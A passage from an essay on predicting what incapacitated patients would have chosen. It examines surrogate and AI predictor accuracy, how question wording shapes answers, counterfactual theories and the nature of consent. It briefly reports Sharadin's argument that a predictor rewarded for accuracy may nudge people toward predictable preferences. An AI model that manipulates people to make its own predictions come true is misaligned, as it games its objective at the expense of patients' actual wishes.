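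Researchers often report Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for this. It starts with the agreement surrogates would reach by saying yes at random, as often as they actually do, and measures how much of the gap between that and perfect agreement they closed. In the first scenario, random answers would have matched 95.1% of the time, so a score of 96% closes only 18% of the gap. In the other scenarios kappa was 0.07, 0.11 and −0.02. Bryant and colleagues think kappa is misleading when nearly everybody gives the same answer, and they prefer a statistic that puts agreement in the first scenario at 0.96. That is reasonable if the aim is for patients to get the treatment they would choose, because 96% of them would. But while the surrogates knew what people generally want, they could hardly tell who was different. Five of the 200 patients refused the drug, and only one of those five had a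 surrogate who predicted it.

Shalowitz and colleagues tested a preliminary version of their population-based treatment indicator, a single rule that ignored patients' individual characteristics. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where they could test it, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates were right 78.4% of the time. The surrogates' score was ten points above their average in the full review. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that these scenarios were easier because they covered familiar things such as coma and resuscitation. A score therefore depends heavily on which questions researchers ask, and 70% in one study may be more impressive than 80% in another.

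An accuracy score also depends on how researchers handle people who are unsure. Bryant and colleagues offered no "undecided" option. Johansson and Broström (2008), in *Turning failures into successes*, object that researchers in a significant number of other studies counted a surrogate's uncertain response as a prediction that the patient would want treatment, because doctors treat by default. If 70% of patients want the treatment, surrogates who always answer "I don't know" would then score 70%.

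### A program trained on Swiss survey answers

Georg Starke and colleagues built the first working predictor to use machine learning (*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, *NEJM AI*, 2025). They used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of people over 50 to predict whether each person would want resuscitation after a cardiac arrest. The best version was right 70.6% of the time on average.

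Earp and colleagues quote Starke's team as considering this as good as or better than typical estimates of surrogates' accuracy. Those estimates come from other people answering other questions, so a lead of two or three points over the 68% means little. *AI help in predicting the patient's will?* (2025), a summary by TUM, the Munich university where Starke works, also describes a fairer test, a comparison with the participants' own relatives. The program did as well as the relatives or better "in this test setup."

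The program's lead over a stranger is probably small too. *Overestimation of survival rates of cardiopulmonary resuscitation is associated with higher preferences*, by Meier and colleagues, reports that 65.2% of respondents wanted resuscitation in a different sample from the Swiss part of the same survey. A program that always predicted yes would have been correct about 65% of the time in that sample, some five points below the trained program's 70.6%. This comparison assumes that 70.6% is the plain share of correct predictions. Some researchers instead report balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy among people who said yes with the accuracy among people who said no. Always predicting yes scores 50% by that measure, so 70.6% would be much more impressive.

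Only 9.3% of Meier's respondents correctly judged how likely a 70-year-old is to survive resuscitation outside a hospital, and people who overestimated the odds were more likely to want it. The accuracy score of a program trained on such answers rises when it reproduces choices based partly on misjudged odds.

No comparable result exists yet for the personalized predictor that Earp and colleagues propose. In April 2026 they wrote that they had not completed and formally tested a detailed prototype.

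### Kim's ceiling

The psychiatrist and bioethicist Scott Kim (2014), in *Improving Medical Decisions for Incapacitated Persons*, argued that better predictors would not help much. He wrote that people's preferences about future medical decisions are only 60% to 80% reliable, so nobody could validate a predictor beyond that range, and surrogates' accuracy already falls within it. He added that a sizable minority of people may have no preferences to predict.

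The following calculation, which is original to this report and not taken from Kim or his critics, suggests that a computer can sometimes agree with a woman's earlier answer more often than she does. The idea that it can't is appealing, because if she agrees with that answer only 70% of the time, it seems absurd to expect a computer to do better.

Suppose each person has a fixed chance of answering yes to a given question and answers independently each time she is asked. Let *m* be the probability of her more likely answer. The best forecast is always that answer, and it is right with probability *m*. If she is asked twice, her answers match with probability *m*² + (1 − *m*)², because she can give either the more likely answer twice or the less likely one twice.

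If Ines's doctor describes the outcome in terms of survival, her probability of saying yes, *m*, is 0.8. If she is asked twice, her answers match 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of the time, while a forecaster who always predicts yes is right 80% of the time. The forecaster does better because he always predicts her more likely answer, whereas both of the answers compared in a retest vary by chance.

A researcher usually knows only the average retest agreement of a group, *a*. The best possible average accuracy for that group lies between

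*a* and (1 + √(2*a* − 1)) / 2.

The upper figure applies when everyone is equally consistent, and comes from solving *a* = *m*² + (1 − *m*)² for *m*. The lower figure applies when some people always give the same answer and the rest answer as if tossing a coin. Any other mixture of people gives a figure in between.

| Retest agreement | Best accuracy, firm answers mixed with coin tosses | Best accuracy, everyone equally steady |
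|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 72% |
| 68% | 68% | 80% |
| 70% | 70% | 82% |
| 80% | 80% | 89% |

Kim's limit is therefore right for one kind of group and too low for all others, by at most 12.5 percentage points. Jabbarian's cancer patients had a retest agreement of 81%. A perfect forecaster would score 81% on them if some had firm preferences and the rest guessed, and 89% if each merely leaned toward one answer.

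Whether surrogates have reached the limit depends on where in Kim's range the reliability lies. At 60%, the best possible score is at most 72%, so surrogates at 68% have little left to gain. At 80%, they fall 12 to 21 points short of the best possible score. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* accepts that surrogates may have reached the limit, but says that only a full-scale prototype could come close to settling the question. A prototype that beat surrogates on the same patients and questions would show that they had not reached the limit, but a tie would leave the question open, because both might lack the same information.

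Kim's general worry still holds after the correction. *Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025) describes a "race toward increasingly complex models" and questions the assumption behind it, that more data and better methods will bring forecasts ever closer to what patients want. Even a perfect program would be wrong about twenty of a hundred patients like Ines, whose doctors all speak of survival, and more emails or medical records would not reduce that number.

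### Memory, changes of mind and a second wording

The calculation assumes that people answer afresh each time and that nothing about them has changed. Neither assumption is likely to hold in a real retest.

Memory raises retest agreement. If half of a group of patients like Ines remember their first answer and repeat it, their agreement rises from 68% to 84%. The formula then gives a best possible accuracy between 84% and 91%, although the true figure is still 80%. Real changes of preference lower agreement. If every patient has a firm preference and a fifth of them change it for good reasons between the two interviews, agreement is 80%, yet a forecaster could have predicted all the first answers. Real retests contain unknown amounts of both effects, so even a precise figure for *a* leaves the best possible accuracy uncertain.

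If a patient changes her mind and later loses capacity, a program trained on what she said in good health may predict her old answer perfectly and still be wrong about what she would say now. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* acknowledges this and points out that relatives face the same difficulty.

Retests normally repeat the question in the same words, so they do not measure the effect of wording. If a doctor asked Ines once in terms of survival and once in terms of death, her answers would match only 44% of the time. Anyone with a fixed chance of saying yes would give matching answers at least 50% of the time, so a rate of 44% would be a clear sign that something about the question had changed the answer.

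A program that predicts yes for every patient would score about 80% on a hundred patients like Ines whose doctors speak of survival. No program could do better, although this one has no information about any of them. If the doctors speak of death, it would score 40%. A researcher who used only the survival wording would publish the 80%, and a hospital where doctors talk mostly about the risk of dying would find the program wrong more often than right.

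If half the doctors use each wording, a forecaster who does not know which one each patient heard can be right at most 60% of the time, while one who does know can average 70%. Learning which wording the doctor used therefore adds 10 percentage points of accuracy, as much as many of the gains researchers hope to make by learning about the patient.

The wording of the request to a language model matters too. In *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, Nathaniel Sharadin notes that politeness, punctuation and word choice can substantially change how well such models perform, and that the phrasing that works best for one model may not work for another. He doubts that anyone could validate a way of prompting across all the decisions doctors would use it for. Earp and colleagues agree that this needs systematic testing, and mention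 combining the results of several prompts as one remedy. Combining prompts may well make the model's predictions more consistent, but it would not make Ines's own answers more consistent. A predicted 60% chance of yes would fit neither of her conversations, however the model was prompted.

### Dividing by a person's own consistency

Some researchers adjust accuracy scores for how consistently people answer. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They then had a language model use each transcript to answer a large social survey as that person would. The participants took the same survey twice, two weeks apart. Their two sets of answers matched about 81% of the time, and the model's answers matched theirs about 69% of the time. The researchers divided 69 by 81 and reported a normalized accuracy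 of 0.85.

Earp and colleagues cite this study as evidence that language models can predict preferences, and give its accuracy as about 85%, approaching people's own consistency. But 85% is the model's accuracy divided by the participants' consistency. The model gave the participant's answer about 69% of the time, often with more than two options to choose from. For models given only a person's age, sex, race and political leanings, the ratio was 0.71, so the interviews did improve the predictions.

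Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) reported a similar ratio of about 0.88 for simulations of roughly 2,000 people, built from their answers to hundreds of earlier questions. When members of the same group tried such simulations on 19 new studies, the correlation between simulated and real answers averaged only about 0.2. A simulation can match many of a person's answers because most people give the same ones, yet still predict poorly how that person differs from others, as Bryant's surrogates did.

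Normalizing makes sense because it avoids counting people's inconsistency as model error, but the ratio is easy to misread because 1 looks like the maximum and it can go higher. For Ines in the survival wording, the always-yes program scores 0.80 and her own retest agreement is 0.68, so its normalized accuracy is 1.18. This doesn't mean the program is a better guide to her preferences than she is. The ratio also makes weak predictors look better. If the Swiss answers about resuscitation had a retest agreement of 80%, which is only a guess, Starke's program would have a normalized accuracy of about 0.88, and a program that always predicted yes would have about 0.82.

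### Forecasts that help to produce the answer

A predictor can also score well by influencing what it predicts. Sharadin compares the personalized predictor to systems that recommend videos. Training rewards these systems for accurate predictions, however they achieve them, and some tastes are easier to predict than others. A system that nudges its users toward predictable tastes will therefore score better than one that leaves them alone. Sharadin thinks this does little harm with short videos but could do serious harm in medical care.

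A program that a hospital consults only after the patient has lost consciousness cannot influence her in this way. But Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion that predictors could fill in advance directives for people to approve or edit while they are still competent. The prediction would then be the default. Going by Halpern's trial of ticked boxes, a program that ticked "comfort" for every patient and was scored against the signed forms would be 77% accurate, sixteen points higher than if it had made the same prediction without showing it to the patients.

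### Whether a questionnaire can stand in for the patient

All these problems concern how well a forecast matches people's answers. Linus Broström and Mats Johansson argue that surrogates aren't supposed to match those answers. Broström (2007) sets out the argument in four steps in *The Substituted Judgment Standard*. First, the decision the patient would have made is hypothetical, so nobody can observe it and compare a surrogate's judgment with it. Second, the usual formulation of the standard does not specify the circumstances in which to imagine her deciding, and these may differ greatly from those of a research interview. Third, they ought to differ, because the surrogate should ask what she would decide if she were well informed, had thought the matter through and were free of undue influence. Fourth, surrogates may be better at judging that than at predicting answers to a questionnaire,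 since nobody has shown otherwise.

Broström traces the mistake partly to a confusion between a preference about a hypothetical situation, which a competent person can have today, and a hypothetical preference, which nobody has. Suppose a man in an emergency department hears a two-minute description of a stroke and refuses the clot-dissolving drug. His wife knows that he refuses most things at first and changes his mind after reading about them, so she says he would accept. The researcher marks her answer wrong, but on Broström and Johansson's reading of the standard, it may be correct.

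But the wife is invented, and the last step claims only that people like her are possible. Some surrogates probably do correct for a hasty answer, but others project their own wishes onto the patient, and the argument gives no reason to think the first group is larger. The third step is stronger, since Meier's respondents understood the odds so poorly. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* adds that people are bad at foreseeing how well they would adapt to a disability, so a prediction that matches their stated wishes may repeat their error. But if a patient like Ines would still waver when fully informed, there would be no single answer to score predictions against, even under ideal conditions. Accuracy studies cannot settle what "would have chosen" means in such a case, because that is a question about counterfactuals.

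Earp and colleagues concede much of this. They accept that nobody can prove a prediction right, but they attribute this to incapacity itself and say it affects relatives, programs and best-interests judgments alike. They conclude that researchers should stop looking for proof and compare the available methods on the same hypothetical scenarios. Where possible, they would also study people close to losing capacity, using only earlier data to predict what these people say shortly before they lose it and, if they recover, afterward.

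This is a reasonable reply if the test is equally unfair to every method, but often it won't be. A program trained on survey answers has also learned the effects of the survey's wording, which helps it on a test that uses the same wording. A sister who has known the patient for fifty years has no such advantage. Suppose a survey asks people like Ines about ventilation in terms of death, and a program trained on it predicts no for all of them, while their sisters all predict yes. On a test that uses the survey's wording, the program scores 60% and the sisters 40%. On a test worded in terms of survival, the program scores 20% and the sisters 80%.

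Researchers could find out how often this happens by randomly assigning several reasonable wordings to different groups of people and scoring every method on each wording. Earp and colleagues already want to test how a predictor's output varies with its prompts, and this experiment would also vary the questions put to the people whose answers it predicts. A method that scored highest on every wording would deserve some confidence. That result is most likely with patients who lean the same way however the doctor asks, such as one whose chance of saying yes ranges from 65% to 95%. With patients like Ines, the methods' ranking could reverse from one wording to the next, and researchers would have to decide which wording was right before they could say which method was more accurate.

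## Is there a fact about what a person would have said?

Even if researchers settled on the right wording, they would still need a correct answer to compare forecasts with. For a patient nobody asked, that means a true sentence such as "If her doctor had asked, Ines would have said yes." This counterfactual may not be simply true or false. It may not specify enough of the imagined conversation, her answer might have been a matter of chance, or the conversation might have created the preference it seemed to reveal.

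### Which conversation?

Broström, Johansson and Nielsen (2007) argue in *What the patient would have decided* that substituted judgment gives surrogates little or no guidance, because it doesn't specify how competent to imagine the patient or what else to assume about her outlook and circumstances. Her beliefs, commitments, mood and the setting could all change the decision.

Suppose Ines's brother tries to follow the rule. He could imagine her when she was last competent, an hour before the stroke, with a headache and a deadline, or at the height of her powers, which he puts at forty, when she was fit and had no patience with illness. He could also ask what she would characteristically have decided, given her personality, or what she would have decided under better conditions than she ever had. Broström discusses all four readings, and the brother may get a yes from two and a no from the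 other two.

Taken literally, substituted judgment can require the opposite of what a patient wanted. Imagine a man who would rather die than live without his mind, and who is now severely demented. If he were competent, his mind would be intact, so he would want life support. A surrogate who reasons this way will keep him alive in a condition he considered worse than death. One repair is to imagine the competent man deciding about the condition he is actually in. Johansson and Broström (2011), in *Counterfactual reasoning in surrogate decision making*, accept that such repairs may solve the logical problem, but think their proponents have misunderstood why substituted judgment matters morally.

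Broström thinks a surrogate who makes a substituted judgment shows respect by taking the patient's perspective seriously and interpreting it charitably. This rules out disrespectful ways of filling in the imagined scene, and nobody has to specify the remaining details. Ines's brother would wrong her by imagining her in a panic, but he does not have to decide whether the scene takes place on a Tuesday or a Wednesday. This approach works well when all the respectful versions of the scene lead to the same decision. But a doctor who speaks of survival shows Ines as much respect as one who speaks of death, so respect does not help her brother choose between those two conversations.

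### Lewis and Stalnaker on ties

The philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the best-known theories of counterfactuals. Both rank possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things could have gone, by their similarity to the actual world. "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true if C happens in the most similar world, or worlds, in which A happens. Stalnaker required a single most similar world, while Lewis allowed several to tie, in which case C must happen in all of them.

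The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* illustrates the dispute with the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian. If they had been compatriots, would Bizet have been Italian, or would Verdi have been French? Neither change seems smaller than the other. Lewis concludes that both "would" sentences are false, and that we can say only that Bizet might have been Italian and Verdi might have been French. Stalnaker replies that our notion of similarity is vague. Each way of making it precise makes one of the "would" sentences true, so it is definitely true that one or the other holds, but indeterminate which.

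Suppose for now that Ines would certainly have said yes to a doctor who spoke of survival and no to one who spoke of death, and that the two conversations are equally similar to what actually happened. On Lewis's theory, it is false that she would have said yes and also false that she would have said no. On Stalnaker's, she would have given one of the two answers, but it is indeterminate which.

Stalnaker's theory fits the way people talk about probability. If a fair coin stays in someone's pocket, most people put the probability that it would have landed heads at 50%, and the same for tails. The two claims cannot both be true, so the probability that one of them is true must be 100%. If Lewis were right, both would be false and each should have a probability of zero. Similarly, if half of Ines's doctors use each wording, it seems natural to say that there is a 50% probability that she would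 have said yes.

The theories also disagree about denials. Suppose Ines's brother says it is not true that she would have agreed to ventilation. On Stalnaker's theory, this means that she would have refused. On Lewis's theory it does not, because it may be that neither is true. Williamson (1988) sides with Lewis in *Bivalence and subjunctive conditionals*. Ordinary speech often fits Stalnaker's theory, since a person who hears "It's not the case that you would live if you ate that mushroom" will conclude that eating it would kill her. In a hospital it is safer to follow Lewis, because a family that cannot honestly say Ines would have agreed has not found out that she would have refused.

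Similarity might also break the tie, but the answer would then depend partly on the hospital's staff schedule and not only on Ines's wishes. Suppose the doctor on duty last month always speaks of survival. The worlds in which he asks her are then more similar to ours than the worlds in which a colleague does, so on both theories it is true that Ines would have said yes. If the colleague had been on duty, it might have been true that she would have said no. In *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, the philosopher Alan Hájek objects that looking only at the most similar worlds makes implausibly specific counterfactuals true. Here it would be true that any doctor who asked Ines would have spoken of survival, although the two doctors could easily have swapped shifts.

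### When the answer is a matter of chance

Now suppose everyone agrees that the doctor would have spoken of survival, and that Ines's chance of saying yes would have been 80%. On the view Hájek defends in *Most Counterfactuals are False*, it is still false that she would have said yes, because any chance of a no, however small, means that she could have said no. Judith, the lifelong Jehovah's Witness, would have had a 1% or 2% chance of accepting blood, so on this view it is also false that she would have refused it. It is even false that a person who jumped would come down, because quantum mechanics allows a minuscule chance that her particles would end up somewhere else.

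One way to avoid this result is to require only a high chance. Leitgeb (2012), in *A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals. Part B*, counts a counterfactual as true, or approximately true, if the outcome would have had a very high chance. But outcomes that are each very likely can be unlikely to all occur together. Suppose that 95% is high enough, and that if doctors had asked 300 patients about a treatment, each would have had an independent 99% chance of refusing it. It is then true of every patient that she would have refused, which seems to imply that all 300 would have. But the chance of 300 refusals is only about 5%. There would have been a 95% chance that somebody accepted, so by the same standard it is also true that somebody would have. A high chance may be enough to justify a decision about one patient, but it does not give a consistent account of what "would have" means.

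In *Does Chance Undermine Would?*, Kocurek discusses a version of this problem with a billion coin tosses. He thinks that such counterfactuals are unsettled, not false, just as "The coin will land heads" is not false today merely because the coin might land tails tomorrow. He acknowledges that tomorrow's toss will settle that prediction, while no toss will ever settle how an untossed coin would have landed. Likewise, no conversation will settle what Ines would have said last month. Kocurek doubts that this difference makes the counterfactual false.

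Stefánsson (2017) defends ordinary speech by proposing that some facts about what would have happened, which he calls "counterfacts", do not depend on any other facts. If he is right, there may be a definite truth about Ines's answer. But nothing about her brain, history or values would reveal it, since all of these are compatible with either answer. A surrogate who knew everything else about Ines could still only put the probability at 80%.

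### A chance of yes for each way of asking

Although these philosophers disagree about "Ines would have said yes," most of them can accept "If her doctor had spoken of survival, there would have been an 80% chance that she said yes." Specifying the wording picks out one of her two conversations, and a chance of yes is compatible with a chance of no. Hájek relies on sentences like this one. As Kocurek explains, Hájek thinks ordinary counterfactuals are false but useful because related sentences about chances can be true. Kocurek argues that Hájek's own principles make it hard for him to keep those sentences, but that is a problem for Hájek's argument, not for the sentences.

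Edgington (2008), in *Counterfactuals*, reaches a similar result without relying on facts about what would have happened. She holds that people who make conditional judgments are judging something under a supposition, not reporting a fact. On this view, a surrogate supposes that the doctor spoke of survival and, under that supposition, is 80% confident that Ines said yes. He can be better or worse at this, depending on how well he uses what he knows about her, even if there is no fact about what she would have said.

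For Judith, this effectively answers the question, because her chance of refusing is at least 98% in both conversations. Ines's brother has two figures, and he cannot determine from anything he knows about her how much weight to give each conversation.

### Questions that create what they test for

In all these cases the conversation could still be a neutral, if unreliable, test of something in Ines. But a test can also change what it is testing. The philosopher C. B. Martin published the standard example in 1994, and Hájek retells it in *Minkish dispositions*. A dead wire is attached to a machine called an electro-fink, which detects when a conductor touches the wire and immediately makes the wire live. The wire would carry a current if a conductor touched it, but until then it is dead. So "live" cannot just mean "would carry a current if touched." If the machine worked in reverse, it would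 make a live wire dead at the moment of contact, and the wire would fail the test although it had been live until then.

Philosophers have long explained dispositions, such as solubility, by what would happen under certain conditions. Preferences could be explained in the same way, and *Analysing with Subjunctives* (1978) includes wanting among the things a philosopher might define like this. On this account, a person prefers ventilation to the alternative if she would choose it when asked. Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions*, describes the general problem with such definitions, which is that a thing may lack a disposition but gain it from the test quickly enough to pass.

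Suppose that talk of survival would have made Ines think for the first time about seeing her niece grow up, and that this would have made her want ventilation. Then it is true that she would have said yes and meant it, but it does not follow that she already wanted ventilation. A conversation can also remove a preference. A man has wanted for years to die at home, but his doctor sounds so alarmed when she raises the subject that he stops wanting it and asks for a hospital bed. Someone who predicted that he would choose the hospital was right about his answer, but the prediction did not match what he had wanted until then.

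Shope (1978), in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*, named the mistake of, roughly, defining a state by what would happen under some condition while overlooking that meeting the condition may change the state. It would be a mistake to define a sleeping person as one who would say yes if asked whether she was asleep, because the question would wake her. The same problem arises if we define people with no view about ventilation as those who would report none when asked. If the question always prompts people to form a view, then by this definition everybody had a view all along, and constructed preferences are ruled out without any evidence from patients.

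Lewis repaired the definition of a disposition by holding the object's internal makeup fixed. Roughly, a wire is live if it has some internal property which, if the wire kept it, would combine with the touch to cause a current. The dead wire has no such property. Hájek rejects this definition too, but it helps to classify Ines's case. According to query theory, her doctor's wording only changes which of the reasons already in her memory she recalls first. If we hold her memory fixed, she was disposed last month to say yes if asked in terms of survival and no if asked in terms of death. Neither disposition is a preference about ventilation, just as a match that would light when struck is not already burning. The man who would choose tea over coffee however anyone asked is different, because what is in his head leads to the same choice every time.

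Little is known about how often questions create preferences outright. The modest shifts in the artefact-free experiments are a poor guide, because participants chose between things such as pictures, which they could see and start to like before the experimenter asked. Ines had never considered a ventilator, so being asked could have influenced her preference more.

### If minds obey laws

Someone who believes in definite answers can reply that all these chances reflect ignorance. A brain is a physical system. If strict laws govern it, then one answer is fixed by a complete description of Ines last month and of everything that would have affected her, including the doctor's words, his tone and the time of day. The 80% would be like the 50% chance people give to heads when a coin has landed but is still covered. Lewis, Stalnaker and Hájek would all have to accept the resulting counterfactual,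 because only one outcome would have been possible.

Nobody knows whether the brain's unpredictability involves real chance, so this may be right, and it is a good answer to anyone who thinks that there are no facts here at all. But each fact of this kind is about one way of asking, described in complete detail. Suppose we listed 200 such ways in which a doctor could have asked Ines, half in terms of survival and half in terms of death. If her numbers hold, she would have said yes to 80 of the survival versions and 40 of the death versions, or 120 in all. It may be true that she would have said yes to number 37, and there is a similar fact about every other version on the list, but none of these 200 facts is the fact about what she would have said if her doctor had asked.

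Strict laws do not single out one of the 200 either. No doctor actually asked, so something has to be different for the conversation to take place. *Unspecific antecedents* describes a common recipe for judging counterfactuals as "Rewind, Revise, Re-Run". One goes back to a suitable moment, makes a change that brings about the imagined event, and lets the laws of nature take over. Strict laws fix what happens in the re-run, but they don't fix which change to make. A nurse might remind the doctor on Monday, when Ines has slept badly, or he might find a free half hour on Thursday. Both changes are small, but they lead to different conversations. The choice of change would hardly matter for Judith, since she would refuse in nearly all the conversations.

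Even a perfect prediction would not show that the answer existed in advance. A woman who knows her husband's sense of humor may be certain that he will laugh at a joke he has not heard. His sense of humor already exists, but he will not be amused until he hears the joke. A forecaster could likewise predict Ines's answer to one exactly worded question from her memories, fears and values, even if she had no preference about ventilators. Counting whatever in Ines fixes her answer as her preference, as a defender of definite answers might, would make the same memories a preference for ventilation if the doctor was going to speak of survival and a preference against it if he was going to speak of death.

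With so many conversations to imagine, a surrogate can usually find one that supports his claim. Wrigley (2011), in *The Problem of Counterfactuals in Substituted Judgement Decision‐Making*, argues that it will often be impossible to tell whether claims about what a patient would have decided are true, and that there is strong pressure to interpret many counterfactuals charitably, so that they come out true. If Ines's brother says that she would have agreed and her sister says that she would have refused, a charitable listener can imagine a conversation that makes either claim true. Wrigley concludes that substituted judgment, understood in terms of counterfactuals, is not an adequate standard for surrogates. He seems right about patients like Ines, but his conclusion is too sweeping for patients like Judith. To make it true that Judith would have accepted blood, a listener would have to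 imagine one of the very rare conversations in which she gave in, or imagine her without her faith.

### Patients who have never been able to choose

Ines at least had values and a history. According to Broström, substituted judgment goes back to nineteenth-century "lunacy" law, under which relatives of a person who had lost his mind could ask for a share of his surplus income. The courts sometimes asked what that man himself would have done if he were of sound mind, and sometimes what any reasonable person in his position would have done. They later applied the rule to people who had never been competent. The only possible evidence about these people was what reasonable people generally do, so asking what the individual would have done had become a legal fiction.

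In *Substituted decision making and the dispositional choice account*, Andersson and Johansson argue that the question still makes sense for some people who have never been conscious, such as very premature babies who will become conscious if they survive. They start from a principle of the philosopher Hawkins, which they read as saying that something can be good for an unconscious patient now if she would respond well to it if she were aware of it, and will later become aware of it. They add that anyone who could care about how her life goes as a whole could also make choices about it. Since neither step requires the patient to have been conscious before, the baby has choices in a dispositional sense. Andersson and Johansson insist that these choices can exist even if we may never know what they are.

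They consider the objection that the same reasoning would oblige us to respect what a mouse or a fork would choose if it became conscious. They answer by restricting the account to human beings whose unconsciousness is temporary, which also excludes patients who will never wake. This deals with mice and forks, but babies pose a bigger difficulty for the account. Whether a lump of sugar would dissolve depends on its present structure, whereas what a baby would choose as an adult depends partly on twenty years of upbringing that have not happened yet and will help create her preferences. In this respect she is like a wire attached to an electro-fink, except that the change takes two decades.

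Andersson and Johansson imagine a surrogate who asks doctors to stop treating a premature baby with Down syndrome, chronic pain and several severe disabilities, saying that the baby would choose not to live such a life. The surrogate's claim about the baby's choice seems to be only a view about lives of that kind. Andersson and Johansson also suggest that picturing the patient as someone who chooses can remind surrogates not to impose their own values. That might help even if there is no fact about what the baby would choose.

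Older children have more settled characters and can often say later what they think of a decision. Wilkinson and colleagues describe Hannah, a 12-year-old whose doctors expected her to die within months without a heart transplant. She refused it and said she would not change her mind. Her story is based on a real British case, in which the girl later accepted a transplant and said at 18 she was glad to have changed her mind.

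A forecaster could ask what the adult Hannah would decide if she could travel back and make the choice herself, or which decision she will later be glad somebody made. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that most of the available evidence bears on the second question, and that the two answers may differ because the treatment can change the person who looks back on it.

Some decisions cause the people they affect to approve of them later. Suppose 90 of 100 children who have a certain operation are later glad they had it, and 90 of 100 similar children who don't have it are later glad they didn't. A program could predict with 90% accuracy that a child will endorse whichever decision the parents make. In other cases people tend to regret whichever option they took, so an accurate forecast would count against every option. How adults reach the decision may also affect the child's view. Wilkinson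 and colleagues suggest that being allowed to refuse may have given Hannah room to change her mind, and that forcing the transplant on her might have hardened her opposition.

If Hannah had died at 13, nobody could have learned whether she would have regretted her refusal. The evidence is therefore lopsided, because later opinions about such refusals come only from children who survived. Forecasters would also have to decide which later opinion counts, because a woman may see the operation one way at 18 and another at 50. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that prediction cannot settle which of the two should guide her parents.

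Wilkinson and colleagues think that predicting what a child would want with full capacity is probably inappropriate if the child will never be able to decide for themselves. Nobody could ever check the prediction, and such children may develop quite different values from the children whose data a program would have to use. The authors would give weight to the preferences these children have now when judging their best interests.

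### Better-informed versions of the same person

Broström and Johansson deal with hasty or ignorant answers by imagining a better-informed and more thoughtful version of the patient. If each patient had exactly one such version, what that version would say might be the fact surrogates are looking for, no matter how much the patient's real answers varied.

In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines a broader form of this idea, that what a person should value depends on what an idealized version of her would value. He argues that a person can be idealized in many ways, that these can lead to different values, and that no further fact seems to make one way correct. Someone who relies on an idealized self therefore has to choose, to some extent, which one to rely on.

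Ines could become well informed in several ways. She might spend a month visiting people who live at home with ventilators and have jobs and friends. She might spend the month with families who watched a relative die slowly on one. Or she might live on a ventilator for a year, adapt to it, and then decide. In each case she would have thought hard about accurate information without anyone pressing her, and she might well reach different decisions. Having all three experiences might not settle the matter, because their order might affect her decision and because they might leave her quite unlike the Ines her family knew. We could let Ines decide which of these versions of herself to trust, but nobody asked her that either, and her answer might also have depended on how the question was worded.

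Idealizing can unsettle even a firm answer. Judith would almost certainly have refused blood however her doctor asked. Twenty years of reading biblical scholarship might have led her to give up the Witnesses' interpretation of the passages about blood, while twenty years of studying the Bible with other Witnesses might have strengthened her belief in it. In both cases she would have known more and thought longer than she did. A surrogate who followed the answer she might have reached through scholarship would authorize the transfusion she had refused throughout her adult life.

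## Can a person have consented without being asked?

Even if Ines's brother knew for certain that she would have said yes to ventilation, he would not know whether she had consented to it, because that depends on what a person has to do to consent. Philosophers disagree about this, though they largely agree that consent releases other people from duties. *Defective Normative Powers* (Renzo, 2022) describes a traveler who is late for a flight and asks to borrow a car. If the owner consents, she lifts his duty not to take it, although taking it could still be wrong for another reason, such as her family needing it more. The dispute is about whether she lifts that duty by making up her mind or only by letting him know.

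### A decision in the mind or a sign to others

On the mental-state view, a person consents as soon as she takes up the right attitude, and telling the other person only informs him that she has. *The Moral Magic of Consent* (Hurd 1996) describes this attitude as an intention that the other person do the act, and holds that consent requires no observable conduct. *The Ontology of Consent* (Alexander 2014) describes it as waiving one's objection, and treats any outward sign as evidence of the waiver. On the behavioral view, a person has not consented until she does something that others could observe. *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment* (Dougherty 2019) defends a version that requires communication when the stakes are high and some public behavior when they are low.

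The mental-state view gives people more control over what others may do to them. If consent took effect only when the other person understood it, someone who emailed a friend permission to borrow a bicycle would not have consented if a spam filter caught the email. Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016), in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, imagine that Jane asks Ken to invite Jim to her party, but Ken tells Jim he isn't welcome, and Jim comes anyway. They think Jim does Jane no wrong. Dougherty replies that Jane acted publicly when she spoke to Ken, and that on his view an invitation to a party doesn't need to reach the guest.

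Renzo's own example involves no public act. A father sees on a security camera that his estranged son is about to take money from the father's car. He cannot reach his son and does not want him to become a thief, so he silently waives his claim to the money. Renzo thinks the waiver works, so the son still behaves badly and shows his father disrespect, but he does not take the money without consent. Renzo admits that some people will see this as forgiveness rather than consent. He argues that we value the power to consent because it helps us shape our own lives, which includes deciding whether someone else's act wrongs us.

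The best argument for the behavioral view comes from Victor Tadros, whom Renzo discusses. A duty limits what someone may treat as an option when he decides what to do. A person who consents acts on an intention to lift that limit for someone else, and she cannot change how he deliberates without trying to tell him. The father on the camera is a counterexample only if he really consents, which is the point in dispute. David Owens, another defender of the behavioral view, stresses that consent is a power to control whether other people's acts wrong us. If someone who could have made a will dies without one, the law decides who gets her property, however firm her wishes were. Consent plausibly works the same way, but this does not refute the mental-state view, whose defenders can say that people exercise this power in their minds.

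Both sides also argue by analogy. Dougherty compares consent to promises, because releasing someone from a promise requires communication. Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan compare it to abandoning property, which they think an owner can do just by deciding to. Renzo objects that both comparisons are circular, and Dougherty denies that deciding is enough even to abandon property.

Alexander and his co-authors raise a further objection, which Dougherty restates with a better example. Two shy, inexperienced people want to sleep together. Each correctly assumes the other is willing, and they have sex without either having said or done anything to show it. On Dougherty's view neither has consented, so he may seem bound to judge them as harshly as a man who has sex with a woman he knows to be unwilling. He answers that both acts are impermissible but the second is far worse, just as murder is far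 worse than stealing a pear. By the same reasoning, a doctor who operates on a willing patient without asking wrongs her, but much less than one who operates on her against her will.

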